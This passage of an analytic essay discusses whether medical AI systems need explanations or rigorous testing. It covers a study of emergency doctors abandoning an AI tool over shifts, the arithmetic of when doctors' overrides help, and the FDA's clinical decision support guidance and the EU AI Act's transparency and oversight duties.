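Most of these designs require more work from the user, so their value depends on how people behave when they are short of time. Sources disagree about this. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that doctors will rely too heavily on AI under time pressure or a heavy workload. *SimClinician* (2025), however, cites research in which physicians with a heavy mental load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice.

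A study in an Israeli emergency department found that doctors may stop opening an AI program. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study, which was published in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, doctors in one of two parallel units could use SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients across both units. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no case where the system harmed a patient.

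Use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue, but the reported figures do not prove this. Doctors late in a shift may also have had more patients waiting, or may already have made the decisions the program was useful for. The decline over four weeks could be partly due to the novelty wearing off. Doctors still used the system selectively, and their odds of using it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology.

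Doctors who never open the program can't be misled by its mistakes, but they also get none of its help. Since 99 of 100 outputs were judged appropriate, underreliance was probably the greater danger in this department. A forcing device that made doctors type a diagnosis before opening the program could worsen underreliance, because they might abandon the program even earlier in the shift. Hospitals could require the step, but tired doctors might then type anything.

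Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, worries that doctors will lose the ability to think without help. Shelly proposes that the system leave one step of each decision to the doctor, according to *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew report from another conference. An experiment described in *AI Watchdog* tested a similar idea. People given partial solutions relied less on wrong answers than people given no explanation, but complete solutions worked even better. Leaving a step to the doctor may therefore preserve a skill but make the solution harder to check.

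## Does a well-tested system still owe its users an explanation?

If a program is as good as SHAKED seemed to be, a hospital might do better to test it thoroughly, tell doctors how often it is right, and stop asking them to study its explanations. Several philosophers and doctors have argued for a similar approach.

### The case for relying on tests

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers are still uncertain why. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they had evidence that patients improved. London therefore thinks that hospitals should judge a diagnostic program by careful tests of its accuracy, and that choosing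 a less accurate program because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

A convincing explanation can also support a bad treatment. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then tested two of these drugs and found that patients who took one of them were more than twice as likely to die as patients who took a placebo. A program that recommended the drugs could have explained its advice well, and a doctor who checked every step would probably have agreed.

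In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this view a philosophical basis. They argue that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. People trust thermometers this way without knowing any physics. For a medical program, evidence of reliability would include the developers' checks, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions vary, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also object that using a second program to explain the first raises the same problem, because someone must then show that the second program is reliable.

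They do not conclude that doctors should obey a reliable program. A trustworthy estimate that an operation would give a patient six more months of life does not settle whether the patient should have it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a more practical case in The Lancet Digital Health the same year. They argued that current explanation methods can roughly describe how a model behaves over many cases, but can't reassure a doctor about a single one. A heat map doesn't show what in the coloured area affected the model's output, so the doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have noticed. They would keep explanation methods for developers and auditors, and protect patients by validating models rigorously, including on data from other hospitals.

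Later experiments mostly support them. Heat maps did little to protect doctors from Jabbour's biased models, and written reasons made lay people worse at rejecting wrong advice about moles. But annotations on head CT scans helped Gaube's participants, who could check the marked spot for a bleed themselves. The argument is therefore stronger against explanations of how a program reached its answer than against evidence that lets the user check the answer.

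Some clinicians also seem to care more about accuracy than about explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed them alerts with two competing explanations, each listing three main factors. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. The clinicians were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the alert was right. They expected explanations to matter most for complicated patients and junior staff, and less once people knew the tool.

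However, every alert in these interviews was right, because the researchers wanted to know whether a poor explanation would make people dismiss a correct warning. A nurse on a real ward doesn't know whether an alert is right, and two conflicting explanations might be a good reason to examine the patient before acting on it. None of the 14 had used this kind of AI tool at work, so their view that explanations become less important with familiarity was partly a guess.

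### What a test result can miss

A trial measures how well a program does on average, but a doctor has to treat one patient. Suppose one patient in 100 is pregnant, and a program is right for half of the pregnant patients and 95.5% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would still be about 95%, and a doctor who relied on that figure for a pregnant patient would trust the program far too much.

Testers can report results separately for pregnant women, but narrower groups soon become too small to test. To be 95% confident that a program errs in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 cases in a row without an error. They are unlikely to find 300 pregnant women who have both sickle cell disease and a suspected blood clot.

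Knowing how a treatment works helps doctors care for kinds of patients that no trial included. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping, so a doctor can predict that it will increase bleeding even in an operation where nobody has studied its effects. An explanation of a program's output could help in a similar way. If it shows that the program flagged a possible clot in a pregnant patient mainly because of her high level of D-dimer, a substance that pregnancy also raises, the doctor has a reason to be cautious about the suggestion. This only works if the explanation accurately reflects how the program produced its output and the doctor knows that pregnancy raises D-dimer.

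An AI system and the conditions it works in can also change after testing. A drug's molecules stay the same, but a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients, and developers update their software. Waymo's problem with school buses began after a software release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The models that seemed to detect COVID-19 were less accurate on X-rays from new sources.

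Supporters of testing can reply that hospitals should keep measuring accuracy for as long as they use a program. That would catch many of these failures, probably more reliably than explanations would, since heat maps have a poor record of revealing flaws that nobody suspects. But monitoring detects a fault only after it has affected some patients and the hospital has learned their correct diagnoses.

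It is also unclear how much testing is enough. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) contrast learning systems with traditional safety-critical software, such as aircraft software. Engineers define the safety requirements for traditional software first, then verify them at each stage. Developers of a learning system train a model, measure its errors and adjust it until they are satisfied. McDermid and colleagues wrote that the standards of the time gave no basis for assuring the safety of systems built this way.

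A dangerous fault can even improve a model's test score. The neural network that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients did well on hospital data. A randomized trial in which doctors followed its advice could have exposed the problem, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. Researchers found it without that risk by inspecting the readable model. This is a strong argument for helping developers understand what a model has learned before they test it on patients, but it doesn't show that each doctor needs an explanation afterwards.

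### Reasons that a patient can dispute

Patients may care about more than a system's accuracy. McDermid and colleagues distinguish expert users, such as clinicians, from people such as patients and mortgage applicants, who usually don't operate the system but are affected by its results. Those affected may want an explanation so they can give informed consent or challenge a decision.

Test results alone give patients little to challenge. Suppose a program gives a man a low priority for a kidney transplant. If the hospital tells him only that the program is right 95% of the time, he can't argue that he is one of the other 5%. If it tells him that the program counted four missed appointments against him, he can reply that he was in intensive care on those dates. But he needs a faithful explanation, because correcting the appointments would change nothing if the program had actually relied on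 his postcode.

Even a faithful explanation may not justify the decision. A feature score might show that missed appointments lowered the man's priority, but not why they should. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model gives a feature a certain weight because that weight made its predictions more accurate in training. To learn why that was a reasonable way to rank patients, the man would have to ask the people who chose the data and decided what the program should predict. They are also the ones answerable for the system's decisions.

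A hospital can test a program and also give patients reasons, so none of this is a reason to do less testing. Patients have the strongest claim to an explanation when people can disagree about what is fair, such as who should receive a scarce kidney. Their claim is weaker when they and their doctors both want the right diagnosis.

### When the AI is usually better than its user

The case for testing is stronger when a program is much more accurate than the person who is supposed to check it. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which medical tests to order.

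According to *Better Than a Doctor*, a Korean news report (Park, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet scored 36%, and those who could not scored 22%. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). According to Park, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases in hospitals. This is a fair criticism of the comparison on the journal cases, but it matters less for the emergency cases, since generalists often have to make the first decisions in an emergency department.

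The study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a high score on them doesn't show how often the system would order needless tests for someone with an ordinary headache. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

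Even so, a gap of 33 percentage points on emergency cases raises the question of whether doctors who override a program like this one would mostly correct its mistakes or replace its right answers with wrong ones.

Suppose a doctor and a program have the same accuracy as in the emergency cases, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
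|---|---|---|
| Program right | 376 | 424 |
| Program wrong | 94 | 106 |

An override improves the diagnosis only for the 94 patients whom the doctor would diagnose correctly and the program would not. It makes the diagnosis worse for the 424 whom only the program would diagnose correctly. If the doctor overrode 30% of the program's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, they would correct about 28 errors and introduce about 42. Accuracy would fall from 80% to 78.6%, even though the doctor would be three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

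In general, overrides raise accuracy only if:

(share of wrong advice overridden) ÷ (share of right advice overridden) > *p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*h*]

Here *p* is the program's accuracy and *h* is the doctor's accuracy without it. For the emergency cases, the right-hand side is about 4.5, so the doctor would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. For the journal cases, the ratio would have to be at least 8.7. The required ratio depends heavily on who is checking. A specialist who was right 70% of the time on the emergency cases would need a ratio of only 1.7.

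Some people can meet such a standard. Spitzer's radiologists did not follow roughly 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of about seven, whether or not it gave step-by-step reasons. Participants in Warren's fact-checking experiment did not use 64% of wrong judgements and 27% of right ones, a ratio of 2.4. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a user's own knowledge may matter more than the explanation.

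If the doctor and the program tend to fail on the same patients, the doctor can correct fewer than 94 errors, and the required ratio rises.

Overrides can prevent serious harm even when they lower accuracy. Suppose the doctor suspects a blood clot in 50 of the 1,000 patients after the program has dismissed the possibility, and orders a scan for each of them. The scans find clots in five, and the program was right about the other 45. If the doctor had instead changed the program's diagnosis to "clot" in all 50 cases, accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 76%. Those overrides would still have reduced total harm if missing a clot was more than nine times as bad as wrongly suspecting one.

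The doctor can avoid most of that loss by ordering a scan whenever they would override the program, and returning to its diagnosis if the scan is clear. Accuracy then rises to 80.5%, but patients undergo 45 unnecessary scans, which cost money and expose them to radiation. A doctor who is less accurate than a program should therefore seldom replace its diagnosis outright, but can still help protect patients by ordering tests for dangerous illnesses it might have missed. The most useful explanation for this doctor would list those illnesses and the evidence against each.

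### What US law requires

In the United States, some software can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets a professional review the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software that meets four conditions:

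1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

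Software must meet all four conditions to avoid being classed as a device. A program that reads X-rays fails the first, so it remains a device however well its results are explained. Software that gives advice to patients fails the third.

The FDA interprets these conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and does not bind anyone. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one that the agency had issued only three weeks earlier. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell professionals:

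- what the software is for, and which patients and users it is intended for
- what information it needs, and how to obtain it
- how the developers built and validated it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- what is known and unknown about this patient, such as a missing test result

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for a patient whose kidneys have failed. It identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and points out missing information. This explanation helps a doctor check the options by comparing the criteria with the patient's notes.

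An explanation of a neural network could be much less useful. The developers could describe the general method, the training data and their study results. This would help a doctor decide whether the program suits patients like theirs, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. The FDA writes that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient would also help, but a neural network may have no readable logic. The condition also depends on what the software is intended to do. Developers don't have to run an experiment to test whether doctors catch more errors, although the FDA notes that some may need usability tests.

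The guidance is more realistic about time. The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease might avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not. The agency also says urgency increases automation bias, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has added wording to the fourth condition to account for time pressure and how far the software automates the decision.

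In other respects the 2026 revision is looser. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes it as part of a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without FDA review. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could include a program that suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and blood results when the alternatives are highly improbable.

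This arrangement substitutes the explanation for the FDA's own scrutiny. That is reasonable for a program that applies a published guideline, since the doctor can look the guideline up. It is more worrying for written diagnostic advice, since even doctors trained to use AI did worse when given flawed recommendations in the trial in Pakistan. A general language model might not qualify for the exemption, because the FDA expects recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. But if one did qualify, the FDA would be relying on doctors to catch errors that experiments suggest they often miss.

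### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems and make them understandable to the people who use them. It classifies systems as high-risk in two main ways. The first applies to AI systems covered by a product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, if an outside body has to assess the product's safety. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which include a few medical uses such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

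The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those built into medical devices. The dates below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act.

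| Article | Who receives the information | What they must receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organization that uses the system, such as a hospital | Instructions that cover its accuracy and limits, and information for interpreting its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | The staff who oversee the system | A system that they can understand, override and stop | The same dates |
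| 86, right to an explanation | A person whom a decision affects | The AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 does not require a reason for each output. The system has to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain that output, but only "where applicable". A developer could probably comply by publishing good test results, including results for particular groups of patients, and clear warnings about when the system is likely to fail. Supporters of testing would approve, and many doctors may find this information more useful than a heat map.

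Article 14 comes closer to requiring an explanation that supports checking. Staff must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to follow the system in a particular case. A doctor cannot make that decision well without some way to tell when the system is wrong. But the article leaves the method open and applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". It is much easier to provide and inspect a button that rejects the advice than to show that doctors press it at the right times, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

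Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but only after the decision has been made. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision, such as a hospital, must give "clear and meaningful explanations". These should be enough for someone to find a wrong entry in their records, but they may not show whether the system was right, because the organization has to explain the decision and the AI's part in it, not the model's internal calculation.

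The right is also limited to Annex III systems, so a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device to diagnose them has no right under Article 86 unless the device also has a use listed in that annex. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

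Many systems will stay outside Articles 13 and 14 even after the new dates. A high-risk system put on the market before those dates must comply only once the company significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit the duties for medical devices where the law on those devices already gives equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars, which come under a different part of Annex I. Vehicle rules determine what drivers and passengers must be told.
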